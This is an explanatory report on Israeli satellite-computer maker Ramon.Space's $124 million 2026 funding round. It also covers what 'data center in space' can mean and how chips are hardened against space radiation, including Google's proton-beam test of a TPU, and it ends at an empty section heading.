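# Ramon.Space's $124 million funding round and the prospect of data centers in space

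## The funding round and the company

Ramon.Space is an Israeli company that makes computers for satellites. On 17 November 2026 it announced that it had raised $124 million, the largest sum in its history. The growth equity firm PSG led the round. The American memory-chip maker Micron Technology, the investment manager Senvest and the Israeli insurance group Phoenix Financial invested in the company for the first time. According to Globes' *Israeli space computing co Ramon Space raises $124m* (2026), the returning investors included the venture capital firms StageOne, Deep Insight and Grove Ventures.

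Israeli newspapers presented the funding as a step toward data centers in space. The Hebrew edition of Globes, a business daily, covered it in Vaizberg's *Building Infrastructure for Server Farms in Space* (2026), and The Jerusalem Post covered it in English in *Ramon Space tech firm raises $124 million to power orbital data center*. An orbital data center here means computing and storage in orbit that serves users or machines beyond the satellite carrying it. Ramon.Space currently delivers onboard computers that serve only the satellites carrying them.

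Ramon.Space's stated plans for the money focus more on its existing product than on data centers in space. Globes lists more production capacity, faster development of new products and growth in international markets. *Ramon.Space Raises $124 Million in Series B Led by PSG* (Chaturvedi, 2026) adds faster delivery of onboard computing systems. *Israel's Ramon Space Raised $124 Million for Computers That Operate in Space* (Blizovsky, 2026), a Hebrew article on the science site Hayadan, names the United States and Europe as the markets. *Ramon.Space Raises $124 Million Series B to Expand Orbital Computing Infrastructure* (Faleti, 2026) mentions orbital data centers as a second purpose of the round, and the company plans to fly a prototype in 2027, but all four accounts put production first.

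### The terms of the round

The company calls this round its Series B. By convention, a young company first raises a small "seed" round to test an idea, then a Series A to build a product and find customers, then a Series B to expand, but companies can label their rounds as they like. *Space Business Review August 2026* (2026), a digest of space industry deals by the law firm Milbank, reports that Starcloud, an orbital computing startup, raised $250 million in August as an extension of its Series A. That is about twice the size of Ramon.Space's Series B.

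The type of investor is more informative than the round's series letter. A growth equity firm such as PSG buys a stake, usually a minority one, in a company that already has products and customers, and expects its money to fund expansion. Compared with an early venture investor, it faces less risk that the technology will fail and more risk that demand will not grow as planned. PSG specializes in software and technology-enabled services, according to The Jerusalem Post, so a maker of satellite hardware is a less typical investment for it, although Ramon.Space describes its systems as software-based.

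Micron joined the round as a strategic investor, a company from a related industry with reasons to invest beyond the return on its shares. Such an investor may want a customer, a supplier or an early look at a technology. Because it can accept a loss on its stake if it gets what it wanted, Micron's investment is better evidence of industrial interest than of expected profit.

Neither The Jerusalem Post nor Chaturvedi gives a valuation or a revenue figure, or says whether any existing shareholder sold shares. Without the valuation, which is the price that investors put on the whole company, an outsider cannot tell how much of Ramon.Space they bought. To take two hypothetical valuations, $124 million would buy about a quarter of a company worth $500 million after the round, but only about an eighth of one worth $1 billion. Growth rounds also often combine new shares, for which the company receives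 the money, with old shares, for which the founders or early backers receive it. The announced spending plans suggest that new shares made up much of the round, but they do not show the exact split.

Ramon.Space has long kept its revenue figures private. In *Israeli spacetech company is delivering products*, chief executive Avi Shabtai told Ovadia (2021) that revenue had doubled in 2020, but gave no starting figure. One large contract has become public since then. Startupim's database entry *Ramon.Space* lists a May 2025 news headline that puts a deal with the satellite operator Eutelsat at $70 million. The deal shows that a major operator is willing to buy from the company, but a contract of that size normally pays out over several years, so annual sales remain unknown.

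### From Ramon Chips to Ramon.Space

Ramon.Space grew out of a 2002 decision by Israel's Ministry of Defense to encourage, for strategic reasons, the development of Israeli hardware for the national space program, according to CTech's 2022 profile *Even space isn't the limit for Ramon.Space*. Ran Ginosar, a semiconductor specialist at the Technion, Israel's technical university in Haifa, was to develop a computer that could withstand the radiation in space, which disrupts ordinary electronics. He spent two years studying whether this was feasible and started a company in 2004. Startupim lists Dov Alon and Tuvia Liran as his co-founders. They named it Ramon Chips, after Ilan Ramon, the first Israeli astronaut, who died in the space shuttle Columbia disaster.

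Ramon Foundation's *Ramon Chips* describes the company as a "fabless" semiconductor firm, meaning that it designed chips and left their manufacture to others. It specialized in radiation-hardened electronics, which are designed from the start to keep working under space radiation. For about fifteen years it remained a small research outfit. CTech's profile describes 20 employees and an insignificant income, most of it from Israel Aerospace Industries and other Israeli security organizations. IsraelDefense's *‘Israel will become an important hub for Space innovation’*, an interview with Shabtai from July 2021, credits the Israel Space Agency with helping to found the company, and Hayadan still described Ramon Chips as supported by the agency in 2018. None of these accounts gives a sum, so the balance between grants and paid orders is unclear.

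The business began to change at the end of 2019, when Ginosar, who had noticed private money flowing into a sector that governments used to pay for, proposed to Dov Moran, the entrepreneur behind Grove Ventures, that they turn the technology into a commercial product. Moran led a seed round in 2020, became chairman and recruited Shabtai, whom he knew from telecommunications and who had never worked in the space industry. Ramon Chips became Ramon.Space. It still designed chips, but it built its business around complete computing systems for commercial satellite operators, with a processor, storage, networking and software.

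In 2023, when Ramon.Space had found a manufacturing partner, Ginosar told the Davidson Institute, an Israeli science-education body, that the company could now offer its computers in larger quantities rather than as one-off products. The 2026 spending list continues that plan, with production capacity as its first item.

This history explains why sources disagree about the company's age. The ministry's initiative dates from 2002 and the company itself from 2004, while Nanosats.eu's *Ramon Space*, an entry in a satellite database, gives 2020, the year of the new business. The most defensible answer is 2004, with 2020 as the start of the company in its present form. The company is funded like a startup, with outside investors paying for rapid expansion since 2020, but its technology is much older. When Shabtai told Ovadia in February 2021 that the company's products had flown on more than 50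 missions, the commercial business was about a year old, so nearly all of those missions must have used chips from the earlier period.

Sources also differ on the company's nationality. Chaturvedi calls it US-headquartered, and IsraelDefense placed the headquarters in Palo Alto, California, in 2021. Globes reports that its primary operations are in Israel, with a presence in the United States and Britain and another center planned in Germany. "Israeli" is the better description because the founders, the state support and most of the work come from Israel.

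Ramon.Space now has 130 employees, and Shabtai told Globes that it is set to double that number. The company had 39 employees in July 2021 and 60 in 2022, when he told CTech that he planned to double the workforce to about 120 over the next year. Startupim still reported 100 in May 2025, so the doubling took three years or more. In the CTech interview, Shabtai also predicted a larger funding round within the year, and the company raised one roughly on time, in June 2023. The company has far more money now than when it set the last target, but the earlier miss is a reason to read the new target of about 260 employees as an ambition with no firm date.

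### Earlier funding and an unexplained $12.5 million

Before 2026, the company had announced the size of two funding rounds. CTech's *Ramon Space*, an index of the site's coverage, dates the news of the first, for $17.5 million, to 25 May 2021. Patton (2021), in *Supercomputing in Space Advanced by Ramon.Space Funding*, names the investors and lists Grove Ventures as an existing one, which fits with Moran's seed round the year before. The second round, for $26 million, followed in June 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Ramon.Space raises $26M to build dedicated servers and storage* (2023) identifies its main backers as the Strategic Development Fund of Abu Dhabi and Ingrasys, a server maker owned by the Taiwanese electronics group Foxconn. Ingrasys also agreed to manufacture Ramon.Space's systems.

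| Date | Sum | Label | Investors named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Not disclosed | Seed | Grove Ventures |
| May 2021 | $17.5 million | Series A | StageOne, Deep Insight, WorldQuant Ventures, UMC Capital, Grove Ventures |
| June 2023 | $26 million | Series B according to Grove Ventures; no letter in other reports | Ingrasys, Strategic Development Fund, Grove Ventures, Deep Insight, UMC Capital |
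| November 2026 | $124 million | Series B | PSG, Micron, Senvest, Phoenix Financial, StageOne, Deep Insight, Grove Ventures |

Both the 2023 and 2026 rounds have been called Series B. Grove Ventures, an investor, used that label for the 2023 round in its notice *Ramon.Space Raised $26M to Take On-Orbit Computing to The Next Level*, and 4YFN's exhibitor listing *Ramon.Space* gave the company's stage as Series B before the latest round. Neither SiliconANGLE's 2023 coverage nor CTech's *Ramon.Space lifts off with $26 million for its space computing infrastructure* gave the round a letter. By Grove's count, the 2026 round would be a Series C. Perhaps the company never officially gave the 2023 round a letter, or later came to regard it as a bridge between two larger rounds. The amounts are the same either way, but anyone who totals the company's funding from a list of round labels may leave out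 one of the two by mistake.

Ingrasys, the Abu Dhabi fund and UMC Capital are not among the returning investors named in the table for 2026. They may still have taken part, since Globes introduces its list with "including". Ingrasys remains a partner and is developing the 2027 prototype with Ramon.Space, as Payload's *Ramon.Space, Ingrasys Aim To Fly Prototype Orbital Data Center In 2027* (2026) reported in March.

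The three rounds of known size add up to $167.5 million. Blizovsky and Chaturvedi both put the total at about $180 million, which leaves roughly $12.5 million unaccounted for. Nexithon Technologies' *Ramon.Space's $124M Series B Is a Bet on Satellite Compute* (2026) gives the same total and credits it to Ramon.Space and the trade publication Payload.

The most obvious explanation for the $12.5 million gap is the 2020 seed round. Nobody has published its size, and Startupim's total of $43.5 million for the years before 2026 exactly equals the 2021 and 2023 rounds, so its total includes no seed money. The seed round would have to have been very large to close the gap alone, since $12.5 million is more than two-thirds of the Series A that followed, and the company had about 20 employees and hardly any income at the time. Rounding could account for a few million, and grants, loans that later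 turned into shares, or a small unannounced investment between 2023 and 2026 could supply the rest. No source breaks the total down, so the gap remains unexplained. It is about 7% of the reported total, too little to change the conclusion that the company raised more than two-thirds of its money in a single round.

### What a satellite has to work with

A satellite consists of a platform and a payload. The platform carries what the satellite needs to operate, including solar panels, batteries, radios, pointing equipment and an onboard computer. The payload does the job the operator launched the satellite to do, and may be a camera, a radar or a relay for telephone and internet traffic. Traditionally, the onboard computer does little with the data the payload collects beyond storing it and sending it to the ground, where larger computers turn it into useful information.

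Most satellites fly in low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 km above the ground. At 550 km, a common height, a satellite circles the planet in about 95 minutes, so it stays within range of a given ground station for about ten minutes at most. During that time it sends its data over the downlink, the radio or laser link to the ground. A downlink of one gigabit per second can carry 600 gigabits, or 75 gigabytes, in ten minutes. The operator must hold any data beyond that for another pass or another station, or discard it.

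Blizovsky gives narrow bandwidth and short contact as the reasons for putting a stronger computer on the satellite, one that could examine images in orbit and send down only those in which something has changed. Shabtai described the same bottleneck to IsraelDefense in 2021 and named three markets for his company: communications satellites, Earth observation satellites and data centers in space. The company was therefore pitching data centers in space five years before the $124 million round, well before it could schedule a prototype.

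A more powerful computer needs more electricity, and a satellite has only what its panels collect. In low orbit it typically spends up to about 35 minutes of each circuit in the Earth's shadow, running on batteries that the panels recharge in sunlight. The computer shares this supply with the radios and the payload, so an operator who wants more processing has to fly larger panels or leave less power for the other equipment. Nearly all the power a computer uses turns into heat, and, as Shabtai pointed out to Ovadia, fans can't cool it because there is no air. After launch, the operator can update the software by radio but normally can't repair the hardware.

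## What "data center in space" can mean

People use the phrase "data center in space" for machines that differ widely in size, purpose and customers. *Data Centers in Space* (2026), a briefing by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for the US Congress, gives the plainest definition. A data center on Earth houses servers, storage and network equipment that provide digital services, and a space-based one would house similar equipment in satellites. This definition is too broad to distinguish data centers from other satellites, because nearly every satellite carries a processor, some storage and a radio.

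The term "data center in space" is confusing partly because the idea has changed. Vale (2026) explains in *What if AI data centres were put in space?*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that it began as a way to process observation data in orbit and support space missions, then quickly turned into proposals for AI data centers that would serve needs on the ground. A headline about data centers in space can refer to either idea.

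### Onboard computers and orbital data centers

An onboard computer and an orbital data center differ in where their work comes from. An onboard computer processes data from its own satellite's instruments or handles that satellite's steering and upkeep, even if people on Earth use the results. An orbital data center accepts jobs from outside, such as processing images from another satellite, running a customer's program, or answering a question typed on Earth.

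Engineers who plan missions already treat onboard computers and orbital data centers as separate options. *When to compute in space* (Thummala and Falco, 2025) lists four places where a spacecraft's computing could happen: its own flight computer, an orbital data center, a computer at a ground station, and an ordinary data center. The paper tests its method on a program that monitors a spacecraft for cyberattacks and must respond within 250 milliseconds. In its illustrative figures, the flight computer takes 90 milliseconds, the orbital data center 180, the ordinary data center 320, and the ground station 600, so only the two computers in orbit are fast enough. The orbital data center costs $1.60 per task, compared with $2.40 for the flight computer. If real prices turn out to be similar, the data centers that Ramon.Space hopes to equip could take some work away from the onboard computers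 it sells now.

Data centers often share their capacity among customers, but they don't have to. *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, describes several kinds on Earth, including giant facilities that serve the general market, buildings that house several tenants' hardware, and government centers that work for a single owner. A machine in orbit with one outside customer can therefore still be a data center. Sharing an onboard computer among several programs doesn't make it a data center if they all serve its own satellite.

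A data center does need a network connection, because outside work can't reach the machine without one. A connection isn't enough on its own, since an onboard computer also sends its results through a downlink. An orbital data center can be one satellite or many. NSDPI compares a single large satellite, with solar panels kilometers long, to a constellation of smaller ones that exchange data. The single satellite avoids the delay of passing data between spacecraft, but damage to one subsystem could disable all of it. The constellation can keep working after losing a satellite, but its satellites may have to fly only hundreds of meters apart, which raises the risk of collisions. *StarMind* (2026), a research proposal, uses a constellation in which several satellites jointly provide networking, storage and computing.

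The definition applies at any size, from a few small processors that accept outside work to a complex that draws as much power as a city. A company can therefore accurately describe its plans as a data center without saying how large it would be.

### Three kinds of work

Whether a data center in space makes sense depends mostly on the work it does. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, divides that work into three regimes, C1, C2 and C3. The classification is Turyshev's own rather than a standard one, but it separates the cases well. The table gives each regime a plain name.

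| Kind of work | Who uses it | Where the data starts and ends | What it competes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing in orbit (C1) | Satellite operators, and satellites that have to act at once | Starts at a sensor or control system in orbit; ends on Earth as a smaller product, or in orbit as an action | Sending the raw data down and processing it on Earth |
| Computing inside a communications network (C2) | The network's operator and its customers | Enters and leaves through the network, from the ground or from other satellites | Processing the same traffic on the ground |
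| General computing for users on Earth (C3) | People and businesses on Earth | Starts and ends on Earth | Data centers on the ground |

Data processing in orbit includes screening out clouds, cropping images to the region of interest, navigating, and responding to faults. The data is already in space, so shrinking it there reduces the load on the downlink. Turyshev therefore compares the value added to the mission with the added weight and power, and does not consider the price of a building on Earth.

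Computing inside a communications network has a different advantage, since somebody else has already paid for most of the spacecraft. A relay satellite needs a power supply, pointing equipment and links anyway, and a processor can share them. Suitable jobs include routing traffic, keeping copies of popular files close to users, translating between communication protocols and looking for security threats. The saving disappears if the processor needs too much extra power, antenna capacity or ground-station time.

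General computing for users on Earth has neither advantage. Data has to be sent up and results sent back down, and the satellites must recover their full cost while competing with facilities that technicians can reach by road. According to Turyshev's calculations, it could work only for a narrow range of jobs that need a lot of computing, little communication and no quick answer, such as large batches of simulations and the rendering of film frames.

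These categories describe kinds of work, so one category can cover different machines. Turyshev's C1 includes data processing in orbit, whether by an onboard computer or by an orbital data center that receives other satellites' images. A favorable assessment of C1 therefore supports the kind of computer that Ramon.Space already delivers at least as much as it supports a future data center.

Writers often disagree about what should come first in orbit because they have different kinds of work in mind. NSDPI considers AI training and large simulations the strongest near-term uses, because they need a lot of power and can tolerate delay. *Which Workloads Belong in Orbit?* (Singh, 2026) ranks the same options in nearly the opposite order. Singh scored each type of work from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including whether the data originates in space. Preparing satellite images averaged 4.2, and training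 a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, averaged 3.0. The scores are Singh's own judgments, and different criteria or weights would change the averages.

NSDPI focuses on the shortage of electricity on Earth and Singh on the shortage of downlink capacity, so each favors the work that would relieve that shortage. Singh's order looks more plausible for the next few years. GAO also judges that smaller centers for data generated in space may be closer to maturity than large ones for training AI, and even NSDPI expects orbital data centers to remain more expensive in the near term than ones on the ground.

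### Borderline cases

A satellite that processes data only from its own instruments, for its own mission, has an onboard computer rather than an orbital data center. One example is Φ-sat-1, which the European Space Agency (ESA) launched on 3 September 2020 and calls the first experiment to demonstrate the use of AI for Earth observation. Before the launch, ESA (2019) explained that the satellite's camera would collect an enormous number of images, some of them useless because of cloud, and that an AI chip would filter those out before transmission.

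The same filter would count as an orbital data center if it ran on a neighboring satellite. Axiom Space's *Orbital Data Centers*, a product page from an American company developing a commercial space station, describes such an arrangement. A satellite sends its raw data to a nearby node by laser or through a relay. The node can filter images, detect features or compress files, and it can hold the data if contact with the ground drops. It is an orbital data center even if it has only one customer and the same operator owns both satellites. Even a node that only stored its neighbor's pictures would count, because storage is part of what a data center on Earth provides.

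A relay satellite that runs customers' software meets every test. Kepler Communications operates ten satellites that pass data to one another by laser. According to SatNews' *Kepler Commissions First NVIDIA-Powered "Cloud Infrastructure" Across Optical Constellation* (2026), the company announced in March that 40 small Nvidia processors on these satellites, an average of four each, were ready for customers' AI programs. Kepler designed the system to run several customers' work at once while keeping each customer's work isolated. *Kepler Communications deploys first major GPU cluster in orbit* (Çelebi, 2026) reports that the company has 18 customers, some of whom may use only the relay service.

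These kinds of work can overlap because Turyshev defines C1 by the origin of the data and C2 by the main job of the host satellite. Kepler's processors sit on satellites that already relay traffic, so they count as computing inside a communications network (C2). But if a customer used them to search its own satellite's images for ships, that would also be data processing in orbit (C1). Both advantages would then apply, since the images would not have to be sent down in full and the relay business pays for much of the spacecraft.

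Axiom's computing unit on the International Space Station, AxDCU-1, is harder to classify. Axiom installed it in the fall of 2025 and describes it as a prototype that will run test applications to demonstrate the first capabilities of an orbital data center. If it processes only jobs from aboard the station, it is an onboard computer by the definition used here. But many institutions run experiments on the station, and a computer that several of them shared would closely resemble a data center with tenants. "Prototype" is a fair description of AxDCU-1 until it regularly takes jobs from outside the station.

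Axiom's two later nodes, which went into orbit with Kepler's relay satellites on 11 January 2026, are a clearer case. *Axiom Space to Launch Orbital Data Center Nodes*, published before the launch, describes laser links that could carry 2.5 gigabits per second between the nodes and other satellites. With such links the nodes can receive outside work, which makes them orbital data centers, although very small ones.

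An orbital data center can do general computing for users on Earth, such as answering chatbot queries. A data center on the ground could do the same job. Starcloud, a startup that raised about twice as much as Ramon.Space in its funding round, wants to enter this market. Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, reports that it raised the money at a valuation of $2.3 billion to run AI inference in orbit, which means using trained models to produce answers. Vale notes that the company already has an Nvidia H100 in orbit. The H100 is a powerful AI chip built for data centers on the ground.

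Neither Turyshev nor Singh considers this an easy place to begin. Turyshev rates interactive services as poor candidates when they depend closely on users and storage on Earth. Singh gives language-model inference an average of 3.2 even when it runs in batches with no user waiting. A text question is only a few kilobytes, so a chatbot would need much less link capacity than a video service, but it would still need a connection when the user asks. If someone on Earth asked a satellite which ships appeared in the picture it had just taken, the job would instead count as data processing in orbit, with a chatbot as the interface, because the main data would come from orbit.

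### Where Ramon.Space fits

Ramon.Space had a design called "Data Center in Space" four years before the $124 million round. *RC64 Space Manycore enabled by SpaceWire & SpaceFibre* (Ginosar, 2022), a set of slides by the company's founder, presents it as a stack of layers. At the bottom, a network connects processor cards, storage cards and accelerator cards, which carry chips for particular tasks such as machine learning. System software of the type that cloud providers use runs above them. Users' own programs run at the top in containers, which package each program with the supporting software it needs.

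Each card carries an RC64, the company's radiation-hardened 64-core processor, to handle the shared infrastructure. Ginosar compares its role to that of data processing units from Nvidia, AMD and others, which take over network and storage tasks from the main processors in data centers on Earth. The cards fit into enclosures, and customers can connect several for more capacity. Ginosar gives the range as "from Edge Compute to Small-Data-Centers". Edge computing means processing data close to its source, so the small end of this range is an onboard computer.

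The slides describe how to build such a machine but not whom it would serve. The enclosures are connected by SpaceFibre, a standard for data links inside a spacecraft, so the network joins boxes that fly together. Separate communication blocks connect it to the outside. The system would be a large onboard computer if an imaging company installed it to process its own pictures, and an orbital data center if a cloud provider rented it out. This may help explain why Ramon.Space can present data centers as an extension of its existing business.

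The company was more specific about users in March 2026, when it announced the prototype project with Ingrasys. Ramon.Space wrote that these centers would "complement terrestrial data centers" and handle data generated in space that cannot be processed efficiently on Earth. It listed Earth observation, communications and government missions as applications. Shabtai spoke of real-time processing and less reliance on the downlink. Nearly all of this is data processing in orbit, though it could include some computing inside communications networks.

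The announcement also lists power constraints and environmental challenges among the limits of infrastructure on Earth. These are the usual arguments for moving general computing into space. But the company named no customer on Earth who would send ordinary computing work to space, and no example of such work, so the passage reads more like background on a fashionable subject than a description of the product.

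By November the company had also made its role clearer. Globes reports that Ramon.Space wants to supply the computing infrastructure for data centers in space, and is also developing systems for satellite-based cellular networks. A supplier can sell to several operators and doesn't have to find the users or pay for the satellites, but it depends on someone else deciding to build the data centers.

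Going by its own announcements, Ramon.Space makes onboard computers and wants to equip data centers mainly for data collected in space. Vaizberg's Hebrew headline about building infrastructure for "server farms in space" suggests halls full of servers doing in orbit what data centers do on Earth. The wording is less extravagant than it sounds in English, because "server farm" is a common Hebrew term for a data center, and "building infrastructure for" fairly describes a supplier. The article's subheading says the company develops computing infrastructure for satellites, and the English version, published half an hour later, doesn't mention server farms in its headline. The Jerusalem Post likewise put an orbital data center in its headline, while its summary describes computers that process data in orbit.

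## How computers are made to survive radiation

Ramon.Space builds its computers around a processor designed for radiation, while Starcloud has put a commercial Nvidia chip into orbit. Both kinds of chip are exposed to the same types of radiation. Earth's magnetic field traps fast protons and electrons in belts around the planet, and the Sun emits more protons in bursts. Cosmic rays, which include heavy atomic nuclei such as iron, arrive from outside the solar system. The atmosphere stops nearly all of these particles from reaching the ground, but in orbit some pass through a satellite's walls and into its chips.

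### What radiation does to a chip

Some radiation damage builds up slowly. Transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, contain thin insulating layers. A passing particle knocks electrons loose in the insulation, and some of the positive charge they leave behind stays trapped there. Over the years, this charge changes the voltage at which the transistors switch and lets current leak through those that should be off. The chip draws more power, becomes unreliable and may stop working. Engineers call the total radiation a chip has absorbed its total ionizing dose and measure it in rads. One rad is 0.01 joules per kilogram of material, and 1,000 rads make a krad.

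A single particle can also cause a fault immediately, which engineers call a single-event effect. The particle leaves a track of free charge, and if a memory cell collects enough of it, a stored 0 turns into a 1 or the reverse. The cell still works, and rewriting the correct value fixes the error. If the particle hits a circuit during a calculation, it can create a brief false pulse that produces a wrong result.

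Latch-up is more dangerous. Most chips contain unintended paths between the power supply and ground that normally carry no current. A particle can switch on one of these paths, creating a short circuit that heats the chip until something cuts the power. If the power stays on too long, the chip burns out.

A particle can also upset the device's control circuits and make the device hang or restart, which is called a functional interrupt. This usually does no lasting damage, but the device loses its work in progress.

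Orbit, shielding and transistor size affect these faults in different ways.

| Effect | Orbit | Thicker shielding | Smaller transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ionizing dose | Rises steeply toward the radiation belts | Reduces it a great deal | Usually tolerate more |
| Flipped bits and wrong results | In low orbit, most common near the poles and over the South Atlantic, where the inner belt comes closest to the ground; heavy nuclei are more common farther out | Stops slower particles but few cosmic rays | Usually more errors per chip |
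| Latch-up | More likely where heavy nuclei are common | Helps little against heavy nuclei | Usually less likely |
| Functional interrupts | As for flipped bits | As for flipped bits | Depends more on how complex the control circuits are |

Researchers disagree about how transistor size affects flipped bits. *65NM RADSAFE™ technology for RC64 and advanced SOCS* (Liran, Ginosar and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Ramon Chips, reports that shrinking transistors significantly increases these errors. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, reports that sensitivity to them has historically fallen with each generation of chips, although the trend ends at transistors of about 5 nanometers (nm). Both can be right, because a smaller cell needs less charge to flip but is also a smaller target,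 and a newer chip has many more cells.

Turyshev gives rough planning figures for the total radiation dose over five years behind a few millimeters of aluminum. They are 3 to 6 krad at 550 km, 12 to 20 krad at 1,200 km, and 20 to 30 krad in geostationary orbit, nearly 36,000 km up, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator.

### Hardening the chip

Designers can harden a chip against radiation at several levels, starting with the circuits that hold a single bit. A hardened storage cell keeps its value in more than one place, so a single particle is unlikely to change it. Designers can also build three copies of a circuit and add a separate circuit that outputs whatever value most of them produce, so the result is still correct if one copy is wrong.

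Triplication takes more than three times the circuitry, so designers often use it only where an error would do the most harm. Cummings (2023), in slides on a chip for particle-physics experiments, describes triplicating the control logic but not the data path. An error in the settings can spoil every later measurement, while an error in the data spoils only one.

Manufacturers can also build the transistors on an insulating layer, which breaks the path required for latch-up. SpaceX's Starlink satellites use a hardened controller chip made this way, with 18 nm transistors, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026).

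Ramon Chips chose a mature 65 nm process for the RC64, its radiation-hardened processor, so that it could buy commercial designs for many of the building blocks instead of developing them all itself. Liran and colleagues explain that the company made its own hardened logic cells and worked out how to protect the purchased blocks, such as memory and high-speed links. It also added circuits that monitor radiation effects and temperature, and produced a test chip to measure how well each part resisted radiation.

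Hardened chips are slower than commercial chips and use older manufacturing technology. Leading manufacturers were already making 65 nm chips around 2006. *Ramon Space RC64-Based AI/ML Inference Engine* (Ginosar, Goldfeld and colleagues, 2021) reports that the RC64 delivered about half as much image recognition per watt as the Jetson Nano, a small commercial AI computer from Nvidia. Hardened chips also sell in small numbers, so each one bears a larger share of the cost of design and testing.

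In return, the buyer gets a part with a known radiation tolerance. Texas Instruments' *F28377D-SEP Total Ionizing Dose (TID) Report* (2025) describes the testing behind one such rating. The company exposed 20 samples of a 65 nm chip to gamma rays, kept five more as controls, and passed the production lot at 30 krad. That would cover the top of Turyshev's dose range for five years in geostationary orbit.

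### How a code repairs a flipped bit

Hardened and commercial computers both use error-correcting codes, which store a few extra bits with the data so that a circuit can locate an error. A simple version, the Hamming code, protects four bits of data with three check bits. Suppose the data is 1011 and a particle flips the bit in position 6 of the seven stored bits.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
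|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | check | check | data | check | data | data | data |
| Stored | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the strike | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each check bit makes the number of 1s in its group even. Check bit 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, check bit 2 covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, and check bit 4 covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. When the circuit reads the bits back, it counts the 1s in each group again. Group 1 has two, so it passes. Group 2 has three and group 4 has one, so both fail. Adding the numbers of the failed groups, 2 + 4, gives 6, the position of the flipped bit. The circuit changes that bit back to 1 and recovers 1011.

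The method works because every position belongs to a different combination of groups, but it can repair only one flip at a time. If positions 3 and 6 both flip, groups 1 and 4 fail, and the circuit flips position 5, which was correct. Practical memories add another check bit that detects double flips. They also use scrubbing, in which the system reads through the memory at intervals and repairs single flips before a second one can occur.

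Error-correcting memory can't detect a mistake in a calculation. If a processor works out 7 when the answer is 8, the memory stores the 7 with valid check bits. Engineers call this kind of undetected error silent data corruption.

### Flying commercial chips

An operator can instead buy a fast commercial chip, shield it with metal and use software to handle the errors. A sheet of aluminum 10 mm thick weighs 27 kg per square meter, so it makes sense to shield the computer rather than the whole satellite.

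According to the survey *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), the software needs several layers of protection. Error-correcting codes and scrubbing protect the memory. The system runs critical calculations more than once and compares the answers, checks that results are plausible, and regularly saves checkpoints from which it can restart. It can also scrub and save more often in the parts of an orbit where radiation is strongest. Protection has to extend beyond the AI chip because radiation can also corrupt the operating system, the drivers and the records of where data is stored.

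In Turyshev's model, a system loses working time when it saves checkpoints, recovers from errors, and redoes the work since the last checkpoint, which on average is half the interval between checkpoints. If saving takes one minute every hour, recovery takes five minutes, and one error a day forces a restart, the system loses about 4% of its time. With ten such errors a day, it would lose about 26%, or about 15% if it saved every 17 minutes instead.

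The lifespan of commercial chips in orbit is less certain. The survey *Space AI* (2025) cites dose tests in which the Jetson Nano kept working under moderate radiation, though its performance suffered. *Space-CIM* (2026) reports that an Nvidia H100 in orbit has trained nanoGPT, a small language model. This shows that a modern AI chip can work in space, but not that it would last five years there. Still, it suggests that the 2021 statement by Ginosar and colleagues that commercial AI chips "cannot perform in the harsh environment of Space" was too sweeping.

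### Google's proton-beam test

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google have published the most detailed test of a large commercial AI chip. They tested Trillium, one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), together with the server that runs it. The test is part of Project Suncatcher, Google's research into clusters of solar-powered satellites that would carry TPUs.

The team used a particle accelerator at the University of California, Davis, to fire protons with an energy of 67 million electronvolts at the chip while it was running. A large cooling block sits on top of the chip, so they fired from below. The protons passed through a thin aluminum chassis, a second cooling block and the circuit board, which slowed them somewhat. The beam covered both the processor and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. Some of the programs running on the chip tested the memory, others did mainly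 arithmetic, and one ran a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots.

To relate the beam to a real mission, the team estimated the dose in a near-polar low Earth orbit that stays in almost constant sunlight. A chip there, shielded by the equivalent of 10 mm of aluminum, would absorb about 150 rads a year, or 750 rads over five years. This dose comes from modeling software, not a measurement in orbit, although Van Berkel writes that Google "observed" it. The beam at its strongest could deliver all 750 rads in under a minute.

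The memory was the first part to show signs of damage, behaving irregularly once the accumulated dose reached 2 krad, almost three times the estimated five-year dose. Everything else kept working up to 15 krad, the highest dose tested, which only one chip received. The team found no permanent failures caused by total dose.

Single-event effects appeared much sooner. The table converts the measured rates into rates in orbit, assuming 150 rads a year.

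| Fault | Average dose per fault | Expected rate in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent wrong result in the TPU | about 17 rads | about 9 a year |
| Memory error too large for the code to correct | about 44 rads | 3 or 4 a year |
| Crash of the TPU | about 5,000 rads | one in 33 years |
| Crash from a fault in the server's processor | about 450 rads | one in 3 years |
| Crash from a fault in the server's memory | about 400 rads | one in 2.7 years |

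The team estimates that a chip answering one request per second would make about one silent error per 3 million answers, and considers that rate probably acceptable. Training a model is harder because thousands of chips work together for weeks and each step builds on the one before. At the rates in the table, 10,000 chips would together produce about ten silent errors an hour. Many of these might be harmless, but the team did not study their effect on training.

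In *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Google's summary of the project, Beals (2025) calls the chips "surprisingly radiation-hard", but that conclusion depends heavily on the shielding. For a similar orbit, Turyshev gives a five-year dose of about 5 krad behind 3.5 mm of aluminum, more than twice the dose at which Google's memory began to behave irregularly. The chip may well last five years in low orbit, but probably only with a thick shield.

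The beam also contained only protons, although Google's description of the orbit includes cosmic rays. NASA tests candidate parts with heavy ions as well, as *Compendium of NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's Recent Radiation Effects Test Results* (2024) shows. Heavy nuclei deposit far more charge along their paths than protons, which makes them more likely to trigger latch-up. The test therefore provides little evidence about latch-up, the fault most likely to destroy a chip. The team also could not count the errors that the memory corrected by itself, because the memory reports them only above a threshold set by its manufacturer. Google and the satellite imaging company Planet plan to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027, which will expose TPUs to the mixture of particles found in orbit.

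### Ramon.Space's protected storage

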